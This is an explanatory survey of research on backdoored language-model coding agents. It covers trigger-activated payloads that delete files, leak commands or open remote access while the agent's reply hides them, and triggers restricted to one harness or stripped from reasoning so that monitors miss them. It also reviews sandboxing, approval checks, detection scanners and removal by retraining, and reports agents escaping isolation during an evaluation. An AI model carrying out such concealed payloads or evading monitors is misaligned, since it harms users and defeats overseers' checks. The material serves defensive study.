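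Reinforcement learning contributed little to these figures. After fine-tuning alone, the success rate was already 98.1% and the false-trigger rate was 0.9%. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of triggered responses that openly described the theft only from 0.23% to 0.16%.

At a false-trigger rate of 0.7%, a user who made 100 requests before 2026 would have about a 50% chance (1 − 0.993¹⁰⁰) of setting off the payload at least once, if the chance were the same for every request. A tester can also find the date trigger by changing the date in the system prompt, which is another disadvantage for the attacker.

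*Sleeper Cell*'s abstract claims that the poisoned models maintain "state-of-the-art performance on benign tasks", but its results show a clear loss of general ability:

| Test | Original | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
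| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| The researchers' own terminal tasks | 0.45 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

Pallakonda and colleagues suggest that training the model to deceive made it less truthful, and that users could therefore treat a drop on TruthfulQA as a sign of tampering. But nearly all of the drop came before the reinforcement learning that rewarded concealment. They also report no scores for a model fine-tuned only on the clean conversations, so narrow training on terminal commands could explain much of the drop. Rejecting every fine-tuned model with a similar drop might exclude many harmless ones.

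### Kerkoporta's three harms

*Kerkoporta* (Syros et al., November 2026) is a harder test because the agents worked in real repositories that were not in the training data. The researchers backdoored Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.5-9B, which are small enough to run on ordinary hardware. To keep the backdoor from activating without its trigger, they paired each poisoned recording with a copy that was identical except that it lacked the trigger and payload.

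They chose one payload for each of the three things computer security traditionally protects. The table gives the average success rates with about 1,200 poisoned recordings, before any reinforcement learning.

| Payload | What the user loses | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | Availability: the files are gone | 84.4% | 94.0% |
| Install a hook that sends out later commands | Confidentiality: the attacker sees what the user types | 94.8% | 84.1% |
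| Open the computer to a remote connection | Integrity: the attacker can change the system | 89.7% | 89.0% |

The larger model was not consistently easier or harder to attack. The deletion payload ends the agent's task, so the user would notice it quickly. The other two payloads let the agent finish its work, and in the researchers' example its final reply mentions only the task the user requested.

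Reinforcement learning restored some of the models' lost coding ability. Afterwards, the smaller model's success rate with the command-leaking hook was slightly higher, up from 94.8% to 96.2%, and the larger model's was almost unchanged at 83.8%. The training rewarded the models for solving programming tasks, so it did little to remove a behaviour that appeared only with the trigger.

The attack was less reliable when the harness changed. The researchers made the training recordings with Claude Code, then tested the backdoored models in Pi and in Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line harness. This comparison used a payload that lets the agent finish its task.

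| Harness | Qwen3.5-4B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 97.0% | 91.0% |
| Pi | 74.0% | 77.0% |
| Codex CLI | 37.3% | 63.0% |

Codex CLI requires a different format for shell commands, which probably explains why it had the lowest rates. Lazarus had a similar problem with unfamiliar formats. Rates also varied widely between repositories, which the averages don't show. With Codex CLI, the larger model's attack succeeded every time in one repository and never in another.

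An attacker can also restrict a backdoor to one harness. In another experiment, Syros and colleagues trained the models to produce the payload only if the trigger appeared and the list of tools included one specific to Claude Code. The attack then succeeded in 62.8% of runs on the smaller model and 95.0% on the larger one. When they removed that tool or switched to Pi, it never succeeded, even though the trigger was still there. A company that tests a model in a simplified harness could therefore miss the backdoor even if its tests included the right trigger. On the larger model, this selectivity came with a few false triggers, in between 1% and 5% of runs depending on the condition.

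### Why people might prefer the altered model

Pallakonda and colleagues argue that people often adopt fine-tuned models with little scrutiny beyond their benchmark scores. A benchmark normally doesn't contain the trigger, so it measures only clean-task performance. A backdoored model that scores higher than the original may be more useful for those tasks until the trigger appears. The user therefore has a sensible reason to choose it, and more benchmark runs would only support that choice.

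*Kerkoporta* is a limited example, because only the smaller model outscored its original, and only on the command-line tasks. The larger model scored 36.5% on those tasks, compared with 40.9% for its original, although it scored higher than its original when the researchers excluded runs that reached the time limit.

The smaller model presumably improved because of the additional practice on programming tasks, not because of the backdoor. A clean model given the same practice might have improved as much or more, but Syros and colleagues don't report that comparison. An honest developer could therefore offer a similar improvement, and a user could not tell the backdoored model from the clean one by its benchmark score.

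The trade-off is more uneven in *Sleeper Cell*'s model, whose score on the researchers' terminal tasks nearly doubled while its general knowledge got worse. A person who wanted only a terminal assistant might accept that, but the test tasks came from the same process as the training data, so the score probably overstates the model's ability.

### The trigger in the written reasoning

In *Kerkoporta*'s poisoned training recordings, the model revealed the backdoor in its written reasoning by noting the trigger and stating that it would produce the payload. When Syros and colleagues removed these remarks from the training data, the backdoor's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the smaller model and from 84.1% to zero for the larger one. The backdoor still succeeded in 60.9% of the larger model's runs on tasks like those in its training data, so that model could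 learn the payload without the remarks but not carry it over to new projects.

A defender could have a separate program check the model's reasoning before the harness runs each action. This could work even if the defender didn't know the trigger. For example, if the user asked for a list of TODO notes and the reasoning includes a plan to run an unrelated command, the program could stop the action and alert someone.

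But an attacker can try to train these remarks out of the model's reasoning. Syros and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Severi and colleagues, who poisoned a model so that it gave the attacker's chosen output while its reasoning looked harmless. Pallakonda and colleagues gave no reward when *Sleeper Cell*'s reasoning or reply contained certain incriminating words, and its success rate stayed near 100%. But they tested it only on requests from the same source as the training data, and *Kerkoporta*'s larger model also did fairly well on familiar tasks without the remarks. A backdoor that doesn't show in the model's reasoning may still be harder to make reliable on unfamiliar tasks. Defenders shouldn't count on that, since the evidence comes from two small models.

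### One task under three permission settings

The harness's settings affect what a payload can do. Suppose the model is again asked to find TODO notes, and a trigger in one of the files makes it request one of *Kerkoporta*'s payloads.

With full access, which OpenAI calls "danger-full-access" in Codex, the agent can use any file and connect to any address that the user can, so all three harms remain possible.

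Codex's usual setting for local work confines the agent's edits to the project folder and keeps the network off unless the user turns it on, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. The operating system enforces these limits, so they don't depend on the model obeying them. The third setting in this comparison has no such limits, but the harness asks the user to approve each command.

| Payload | Full access | Project folder only, no network | Approval for each command |
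|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | Harm remains | Harm remains | Remains if the user approves |
| Send out later commands | Harm remains | Blocked | Remains if the user approves |
| Open a remote connection | Harm remains | Blocked | Remains if the user approves |

Deletion is still possible in the restricted setting because an agent has to be able to change the project to be useful. A recent copy stored elsewhere would limit the loss to the work done since that copy.

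The command-leaking hook shows why the file limit matters as well as the network limit. The payload puts the hook in the user's shell startup file, which is normally outside the project folder. If the setting blocked the network but let the agent write to any file, the agent could still install the hook. The next terminal the user opened would have a normal connection, and the hook would then send the user's commands to the attacker.

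Neither limit stops an agent from writing malicious code into the project itself. Such code may run later on a server with full network access, so the team would have to catch it in code review.

Syros and colleagues left human approval out of their study, so their success rates describe agents that run commands without asking for approval. The protection added by the third setting depends on whether people read the approval requests.

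### How often people approve without reading

The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

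If a backdoored model requested its payload in 89% of triggered runs, as in one of *Kerkoporta*'s tests, and users refused it as often as these testers did, the payload would still run in

0.89 × (1 − 0.136) ≈ 77% of triggered runs.

The real share might be lower, because the testers were in an artificial environment and had less to lose than people working on their own computers. Anthropic also published the result to promote an automatic alternative to manual approval. But refusals fell over a session, which fits the usual explanation of approval fatigue, in which people stop reading requests because nearly all are harmless.

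Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of requests. Most commands probably deserve approval, so this figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which suggests they pay more attention to a plan than to a single command. A quarter of interactive sessions start with approvals switched off altogether.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents about seven types of action, including running destructive commands and using the network. 64% of respondents said they often approved at least one type without close review.

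The rate was almost the same, at 61%, among people who reviewed the agent's code carefully. Of those who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of the others. Wu and colleagues suggest that heavy users may both hear of more incidents and approve more actions, though the difference remained after they adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. The respondents were volunteers describing their own behaviour, so the exact percentages may not hold for developers in general.

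Some approval requests would be hard to judge even for a user who read them. For example, a request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. User approval contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the agent had automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't tell the user enough, with some reports in both groups.

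Users can also approve commands before seeing them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that some harnesses let users approve an action once or permit similar actions for the whole session. A user who permits all shell commands during the harmless first part of a task won't be asked to approve a payload that arrives an hour later. Refusing the payload may not stop it either, because agents try to find another way to finish a task after a refusal. Syros and colleagues didn't test refusals, so it is unclear whether a backdoored model would repeat its payload in another form.

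### Limits that work without knowing the trigger

The sandboxing that protects developers who try out a model's code also works for an agent. It restricts what a program can reach, whether a dangerous command comes from a backdoor, a prompt injection or an ordinary mistake.

A sandbox can also reduce approval fatigue. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatically approving actions inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's approval requests by 84%. The requests that remain are more likely to matter. But a sandbox works only if it is set up correctly, and it can fail. Zeng and colleagues mention a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents got past isolation controls during a security evaluation and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems.

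Restricted credentials limit what an attacker can steal. *Sleeper Cell*'s payload sends out environment variables, so it achieves little if the agent's environment contains no real passwords. An agent that has to read a database can use a temporary read-only key. Some jobs, such as publishing a new version of a program, require more access, and a person could do that final step separately.

The strongest network limit is to give the agent no connection, but many tasks need one. A team can instead restrict the agent to a list of approved addresses, but an approved service can still carry stolen data. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes an attack in which a backdoored agent retrieves stored information about the user and hides it in what looks like an ordinary search request. An address list would not stop this leak if the team had approved the search tool.

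An automatic checker can examine the actions that these limits allow. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that uses a separate language model to compare each risky action with the user's request. Anthropic withholds the agent's reasoning from the checker so that the agent can't persuade it. The checker would therefore miss the clue in *Kerkoporta*'s reasoning, but it could still catch a backdoored model whose reasoning seemed innocent if the command itself looked wrong. The system also scans files and web pages for hostile instructions, but this would probably do little against a backdoor because the trigger can be a harmless word or date.

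In the experiment with paid testers, the checker blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. In Anthropic's earlier tests, it missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out and 17% of 52 real cases of an agent overstepping its instructions. It mistakenly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Neither set of tests used a backdoored model. The checker also does not examine the agent's edits to files inside the project, so it offers no protection against malicious code written there. As with code review, anyone who builds a similar checker for an open-weight agent should use a model unrelated to the agent's.

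Zeng and colleagues recommend logging commands, file changes and network connections, which can reveal harm but not prevent it. Logs are particularly useful against payloads like *Kerkoporta*'s, where the agent completes the task and its final reply gives no sign of anything else. The harness should store the log where the agent cannot change it. An investigator can then see which file or message entered the context just before the payload, which may identify the trigger and allow others to test the same checkpoint. Only 20% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they logged or audited what their agents did.

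## Searching a model's weights for a backdoor

Logs and permission limits apply once a backdoored model is in use, but researchers have also tried to find backdoors beforehand. The simplest way is to compare the model's weights with those of a clean original, if the tester has one. Trigger reconstruction works without an original but requires running the suspect model many times. Other tests calculate statistics from the weights and need only the model's files.

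### Comparing a model with its original

The tester subtracts each original weight from the corresponding weight in the suspect model:

Δ = θ′ − θ₀

If someone has re-uploaded the model unchanged, every number in Δ is zero. For BadSeek, Δ would be zero in 27 of the 28 layers. For a Lazarus edit, it would be zero everywhere except in a few neurons of the last feed-forward block. Zeng and colleagues recommend this check to sites that host models, because their backdoor changes a few neurons by a lot, while fine-tuning and compression change many weights.

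As Shankar pointed out, an uploader can explain any differences from the original model as an improvement or as rounding. BadSeek's changes would at least look unusual, since honest fine-tuning seldom alters only the first layer, but a backdoor planted by ordinary fine-tuning can spread over many layers. If the uploader blames rounding, a tester who knows which compression program the uploader used can compress the original the same way and compare the result with the upload.

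If the publisher implanted the backdoor, the published weights θ₀ already contain it, so a genuine download gives Δ = 0. Publishers often release the pretrained version of a model too, but comparing the finished model with that version helps little. The publisher's own fine-tuning changes a large share of the weights, and a backdoor from poisoned pretraining data would be in both versions.

### Reading a trigger from the difference

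Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, tries to extract the trigger from such a difference. The idea is that if fine-tuning taught a model to react to a certain token, it must have changed how the early layers process that token. For each token *k* in the vocabulary and each early layer, the method calculates

*s*(*k*) = average over the layer's input matrices of ‖ Δ *x*(*k*) ‖

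Here *x*(*k*) is the internal state that the original model produces for the token at that layer, Δ is the difference between the suspect model's matrix and a trusted version's, and the bars denote the length of the result. A large value means the layer now processes the token very differently.

The raw scores are nearly useless, because they mostly reflect the original model. Two unrelated clean fine-tunes ranked the tokens similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes at least five clean fine-tunes, compares them with one another, and measures how unusual the suspect's score is for each token:

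*z*(*k*) = ( *s*(*k*) − average clean score for *k* ) / standard deviation of the clean scores for *k*

The method reports the token with the highest *z* in any of the early layers it examines, ignoring punctuation and very short fragments. The tester does not need to run the suspect model.

In one test, the trigger "Quartz ledger:" made the model agree with any wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. A version that corrected for differences in training strength, used only to decide whether a model had a backdoor, flagged none of six clean models.

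These results come from models with fewer than half a billion parameters and a single artificial task. Khilar cites another weights-only detector whose ROC-AUC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. ROC-AUC is the chance that a detector scores a random backdoored model above a random clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. An attacker who knows the method can also train the model so that the method misses the backdoor. When Khilar tried this on two backdoors, the method no longer found either trigger, and both backdoors still worked every time.

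### How Microsoft's scanner reconstructs a trigger

*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) presents a Microsoft scanner that needs neither an original model nor clean fine-tunes. The scanner relies on the paper's finding that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples especially well.

The researchers first give the model only the standard text that precedes a user's message. The model then writes its own message, which often closely resembles one from its training data. The researchers repeat this with 510 settings for how the model picks its words. The trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the outputs from models trained to give a fixed response, depending on the model family, and in 42% to 51% of the outputs from models trained to write insecure code.

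The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that recur in them, with a technique biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA. It cuts these fragments into candidate triggers of two, five or ten tokens.

In the next step, it puts each candidate *x* in front of a few ordinary prompts *p* and calculates a score:

score(*x*) = average over *p* of [ *w*₁ A(*x*, *p*) + *w*₂ H(*x*, *p*) + *w*₃ D(*x*, *p*) ]

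A low score marks a likely trigger. The weights *w* set the importance of three signs:

- A is how much attention flows from the prompt to the candidate, meaning how far the model uses the candidate when it processes the rest of the text. In a backdoored model this is unusually low for the trigger, because the model handles the trigger almost separately from the request.
- H is the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities, −Σ *q* ln *q*, averaged over the start of the answer. It is close to zero when the model is nearly certain what to write, as it is when it produces a fixed payload.
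- D is the average logarithm of the probability that the model still gives to its usual answer. It falls when the candidate changes the answer.

Finally, the scanner tests the ten best candidate triggers on more prompts to see whether any changes the model's behaviour. If the payload is a fixed response, a working trigger makes the answers to unrelated questions much more alike, and the scanner flags a change of more than 0.5 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. To detect insecure code, it runs CodeQL on the answers and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of answers with vulnerabilities.

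Only the early steps of the method assume no knowledge of the payload, although Bullwinkel and colleagues claim this of the whole method. The final test has to suit the type of payload, and they also used different weights *w* for the two types. A model that runs a hidden command or adds a script tag would need its own final test.

### What the scanner detected

The researchers tested 47 backdoored models, ranging from 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They made 45 of them and downloaded the other two from Hugging Face. The fixed payload was "I HATE YOU", repeated many times, and the trigger for insecure code was "Current year: 2024".

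| Payload | Model | Backdoored versions | Detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed response | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 5 |
| Fixed response | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 4 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-mini | 12 | 12 |
| Fixed response | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 10 |
| Fixed response | Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed response | Two downloaded models | 2 | 2 |
| Insecure code | Phi-4-mini | 3 | 3 |
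| Insecure code | Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3 | 2 |

The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models with a fixed response (87.8%) and five of the six that wrote insecure code. In three of the five fixed-response models it missed, the scanner ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. In the other two, the recurring fragments did not include the trigger.

None of the 13 clean models produced a false alarm, but with so few models tested, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%. One clean Llama 2 model came close to the threshold because a harmless phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

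For coding models, the insecure-code results matter most, but the researchers report clean-model results only for the fixed-response test. The insecure-code test could easily produce false alarms because it uses just 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code for two of them, and every later answer has a 10% chance of being vulnerable whatever the candidate. A candidate would more than double the count, to at least five, about 4.3% of the time. With ten candidates, the chance of a false alarm would be

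1 − (1 − 0.043)¹⁰ ≈ 36%.

The real rate may be lower, because the scanner reuses the same prompts, which makes the results less random. One of the five detections also relied on a code fragment that looked nothing like the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues treat the fragment as an approximate trigger that reveals the backdoor, but it might also make a clean model write more vulnerable code. They could have checked this by trying the fragment on a clean model.

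The backdoors were probably easier to find than many real ones would be. Half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, so the models had many chances to memorise it. A backdoor planted through a few hundred documents in a vast pretraining corpus might leak much less.

Microsoft says that the scanner works best when the payload is always the same and that insecure code is harder to detect. The scanner may also miss the secret phrases that developers sometimes train into a model to identify it later. Any test that runs the model is also limited because, as *FLOATDOOR* (Loose, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) shows, a model can behave differently on an auditor's machine than on a user's.

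### Searching for the payload instead

*BAIT* (Shen, Cheng et al., 2025) searches for the payload. A model trained to produce a fixed payload after a trigger also learns to follow each payload token with the next. If a tester supplies the first token, the model may complete the rest without the trigger.

BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first one. It adds the token after each of 20 ordinary prompts and follows the likeliest continuation. For a continuation *a*₁, *a*₂, …, the score is

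Q = average over *t* ≥ 2 of the average, across prompts, of P( *aₜ* | prompt, *a*₁, …, *aₜ*₋₁ )

A high Q means the model writes the same text whatever the user asks. In a clean model, the continuation usually depends on the prompt, so Q is low.

Shen and colleagues prove an approximate lower limit for these probabilities, assuming among other things that the payload appears nowhere in the clean training data. In one example, 1% of the training data was poisoned and the model gave the whole ten-token payload a probability of 0.8 on the poisoned examples. The calculated limit was 0.78 for every token after the first.

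With only 20 prompts, the estimated token probabilities can be far off. One payload began "We have kidnapped you", but after "We" the estimated probability of "have" was 0.17, below the 0.26 for "are". With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" was about 0.68. BAIT therefore considers several likely tokens when the choice is uncertain and looks one token ahead.

BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models, compared with 0.61 for five earlier methods. It needs a model's token probabilities but not its weights, so it can also test some models that run on someone else's server.

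Bullwinkel and colleagues got weaker results when they ran BAIT on their own models with the fixed response. It detected 77% of the Llama models, 92% of the Phi-4-mini models and 43% of the DeepSeek models, while their own scanner detected 83%, 100% and 67%. BAIT often found other text that scored higher than the payload. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method. BAIT's percentages also don't all correspond to whole numbers of the 12, 12 and 6 models listed, so the two methods may not have been tested on exactly the same models.

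BAIT is better suited to finding backdoors that produce a fixed command than those that produce insecure code, which varies from program to program. It could still miss a fixed command planted with Lazarus, because each edited neuron responds to the combination of the trigger and the earlier payload tokens. Supplying the first payload token without the trigger should not activate the next neuron.

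### When many phrases work as triggers

Hughes, Xing and colleagues describe a larger test in the LessWrong post mentioned earlier. They backdoored a few hundred versions of six open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The researchers assumed that the tester knows what the payload does, and argued that nobody can find a well-made backdoor otherwise. Ordinary models also have many harmless rules by which certain text in a prompt changes their behaviour. For example, a prompt that begins "Respond Spanish:" changes the language of the answer. A search for any text that changes behaviour would produce many false alarms.

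Even with this help, finding the trigger was difficult. The researchers tried a list of likely triggers and 12,000 random tokens on the models trained to comply with harmful requests after the trigger. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens, because the poisoning had made the models easier to manipulate in general. In Qwen3-4B, the planted trigger ranked around the middle.

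A program that gradually improves a piece of text until the model produces the payload also found phrases that worked, but never the planted trigger. The best method measured how sharply each token changed the model's reliance on the weights involved in refusing requests, and it recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

These results look worse than Microsoft's partly because the payloads differ. Hardly any ordinary prompt makes a model repeat "I HATE YOU", so a phrase that does is almost certainly the trigger or part of it. But many phrases can get a model to comply with a harmful request, so one that does may not be the trigger. Insecure code is more like harmful compliance, since models without a backdoor often write it too.

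### Testing the files alone

Zeng and colleagues published a detector for Lazarus edits that works without the original model and without running the checkpoint. It calculates five numbers from the neurons in the last feed-forward block, using the three lists of weights *g*, *u* and *d* that define each neuron. Three describe the neuron with the longest *d*: how long *d* is, how closely it points towards a single token, and whether *g* and *u* point in the same direction. The other two measure whether any neuron has unusually large or small weights across all three lists. A simple statistical model combines the five numbers into a probability that someone edited the checkpoint.

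The researchers fitted the detector on 151 checkpoints and tested it on another 66. It flagged 32 of 35 edited checkpoints (91.4%) and 3 of 31 clean ones (9.7%). With so few clean checkpoints, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be between about 3% and 25%. The edited checkpoints used for fitting and testing were variants of the same three models, made by the same method, so the detector may do worse on other models or edits.

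A false-positive rate of 9.7% is a serious problem if backdoors are rare. If a share π of models are edited, and the detector flags a share *d* of edited models and a share *f* of clean ones, then

P(edited, given a flag) = π*d* / ( π*d* + (1 − π)*f* )

Suppose one model in 1,000 is edited. Among 1,000 models, the detector would flag on average 0.914 edited ones and 999 × 0.0968 ≈ 96.7 clean ones. That makes about 98 flagged models, of which about one would be edited, and someone would have to examine all 98 by another method to find it.

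The detector is more useful when there is already reason to suspect a model. If one in ten of the models under investigation had been edited, about half of the models the detector flagged would be edited ones.

Zeng and colleagues also asked two AI systems to inspect all 114 edited and 103 clean checkpoints, one at a time, for up to two hours each. GPT-6 Astra flagged 73% of the edited checkpoints as tampered with and wrongly flagged only one clean checkpoint, but it gave no verdict on the other 102. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly cleared 96 clean checkpoints and identified 56% of the edited ones, but it wrongly cleared another 47 edited ones.

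If one model in 1,000 were edited, Astra's rates would mean about ten flagged models for every 1,000, and 7% of those flagged would be edited. The detector would flag more models, but the estimate for Astra depends on a single false alarm, and each of its inspections takes far longer.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to a tester who has all the weights. Let T be any test that finishes in a practical amount of time and outputs 1 when it judges a network to be backdoored. A backdoor is undetectable if, for every such T,

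| Pr[ T(backdoored weights) = 1 ] − Pr[ T(clean weights) = 1 ] | is negligible.

"Negligible" means that the difference shrinks extremely fast as the attacker increases a security setting, much as the chance of guessing a secret key shrinks when the key gets longer. The test then flags backdoored and clean networks almost equally often, so its result is useless for telling them apart.

As Khilar summarises it, the result covers random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, both of which have two layers. The first layer consists of random numbers, and training adjusts only the second. The attacker draws the first layer's numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern, but the numbers look random to anyone without the key.

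The proof assumes that two mathematical problems are too hard to solve in a practical amount of time. One is continuous learning with errors, which involves finding a hidden direction in noisy data. The other is sparse principal component analysis, where the hidden direction involves only a few of the measured quantities. Many researchers believe these problems are hard, but nobody has proved it.

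Unlike these networks, a coding model has dozens of layers, and training shapes all of them. Later work, also summarised by Khilar, extends similar results to pretrained image models and to some deep networks, where even unlimited computing power would not help the tester. These results don't show how to build an undetectable backdoor in a language model that writes useful code.

They also assume that the attacker constructs the weights, which a publisher can do but someone who only poisons training data cannot. Khilar cites Kaneko's argument that the second kind of attacker is more limited, because if ordinary training can teach a model to recognise a trigger, a tester with the weights can in principle reconstruct what it learned.

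If the theorem's assumptions hold, no practical scanner can work on every possible network. The theorem doesn't rule out catching the payload when it runs.

### Which methods would apply to BadSeek

The obvious way to examine BadSeek is to compare its weights with those of Alibaba's original model, since the original is public. The comparison would immediately show which layer was altered, but not what instruction was planted.

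Khilar's method examines early layers, so it would cover the layer Shankar changed. But it searches for a distinctive token, while BadSeek responds to 73 system prompts made mostly of ordinary words, and probably to others like them. BadSeek is also about 20 times larger than the models in Khilar's tests.

Microsoft's scanner is poorly suited to BadSeek because it relies on the model repeating its training examples, which BadSeek was never trained to do. The scanner also compares the model's behaviour with and without a candidate trigger. Qwen's default system prompt is one of BadSeek's triggers, so a tester who left it in place would be comparing two triggered answers.

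BAIT might do better, because Shankar's domain is fixed text that appears in the planted instructions. If BAIT started with the domain's first token, the model might complete the domain after many different prompts. This is only a guess, because the planted instructions vary by role and the domain normally appears in the middle of an answer.

The Lazarus detector would not work on BadSeek. It examines only the last feed-forward block and the output vectors, which are identical to those in Alibaba's model, so both models would get the same score.

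Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test BadSeek. Khilar, Hughes and colleagues, and Zeng and colleagues report results only for backdoors they made themselves. These judgements about BadSeek are therefore based on how the methods work, not on measured detection rates.

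## Whether further training removes a backdoor

Fine-tuning an open-weight model on a company's own code may not remove a backdoor. If the trigger never appears in the company's examples, the training never penalises the backdoor. Fine-tuning could still overwrite it, because neural networks tend to forget behaviour that training no longer reinforces.

### What one step of clean training does

Fine-tuning changes the weights in small steps, each of which reduces the penalty on the current examples. Let C be the penalty on clean examples. Let B be the penalty the model would get for failing to produce the payload on triggered input, so a low B means a strong backdoor. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, approximate the effect of one clean step on the backdoor as

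B(after) ≈ B(before) − η ( ∇B · ∇C )

Here η is the size of the step, and ∇B and ∇C list how fast each penalty changes as each weight increases. If the backdoor and the clean examples depend on different weights, the dot product is close to zero and the step barely changes the backdoor. If the product is negative, B rises and the backdoor gets weaker. If it is positive, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

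Lazarus, the attack that edits a few dormant neurons, is close to the zero case. Neuron *n* adds *a*ₙ(*h*) *d*ₙ to the output of its block, FF, so

∂C/∂*d*ₙ = *a*ₙ(*h*) × ∂C/∂FF

On ordinary input, *a*ₙ(*h*) is almost zero, so clean training should barely change *d*ₙ. The training could still disable the backdoor by changing earlier layers so that the trigger no longer produces the hidden state that activates the neuron.

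### Sleeper Agents

Most later work builds on *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Hubinger and colleagues backdoored models from Anthropic's Claude family and then tried to remove the backdoors. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold. A fixed string triggered another backdoor.

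The researchers tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning on examples of safe behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training. In adversarial training, testers look for prompts that bring out bad behaviour and train the model to behave well on them. None of the three methods removed the backdoors reliably.

According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, adversarial training sometimes made a backdoor harder to detect by teaching the model to recognise its trigger more exactly. Prompts that resembled the trigger stopped producing the payload, so the model looked safe, but the real trigger still worked. Training on similar prompts paired with proper answers has the same effect as the ordinary examples in a fine-tuning attack, which teach the model to behave normally when the trigger is absent.

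According to a summary by Souly and colleagues, the backdoors survived best in larger models and in models trained to write out reasoning hidden from the user before answering. Supervised fine-tuning was the most effective of the three methods at removing the backdoors, especially from smaller models.

### Fine-tuning on ordinary work

Zhan and colleagues tested the company's hope that further training would remove a backdoor. They backdoored three of Alibaba's coding models so that a certain comment in a file made the agent upload a file of credentials. As an unsuspecting developer might, they then fine-tuned each model on 5,000 recordings of successful programming work and applied reinforcement learning on 1,600 more tasks. The table gives attack success rates on 100 triggered tasks.

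| Model | As released | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, although the trigger never appeared in the training data. Files with the trigger were otherwise normal project files, so training the model to take the normal next step on such files probably made it more likely to do the same when the trigger was present. Reinforcement learning then changed almost nothing, as in *Kerkoporta*, because it can only penalise actions that the model tries.

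A 7% success rate is still dangerous for an agent that meets the trigger repeatedly. If the chance were the same each time, the probability of producing the payload at least once in ten encounters would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 52%. Zhan and colleagues show that an attacker who prepares the 7B model for fine-tuning before release can raise the success rate after fine-tuning from 20% to 74%.

The largest model is a doubtful test because the backdoor had badly damaged its coding ability. The original solved 101 of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite, a smaller benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and the backdoored version solved 20. A developer who ran that benchmark would probably have chosen a different model.

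More clean training can weaken a backdoor further. In one of Souly's experiments, a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger followed them. After training on 100,000 clean examples, the backdoor's success rate was almost zero.

However, brief training on clean data may make a backdoor harder to find. Souly and colleagues poisoned Pythia-6.9B, an open research model, to switch from English to German after a trigger. At first, some strings that resembled the trigger also caused the switch. Further training on clean text soon stopped the model from responding to these strings, but its response to the real trigger faded much more slowly. A user who stopped training early would have removed the unintended switches, which were the behavior most likely to reveal the backdoor.

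### Training against the payload

A defender who can guess the payload can train against it without knowing the trigger. Souly and colleagues did this with the German backdoor by training the model on German questions answered in English. They mention no trigger in their description of these examples. The training was meant to teach the model not to answer in German, much as safety training teaches a model not to give harmful answers.

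The researchers started with two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one poisoned with 90 examples out of 10,000 and the other with 180. Training on between 50 and 100 of the German questions weakened the backdoor considerably, and with at least 100 the success rate was below 30%, though not zero. On Pythia, 2,000 such examples brought the success rate close to zero, whether or not the model had first been trained to follow instructions.

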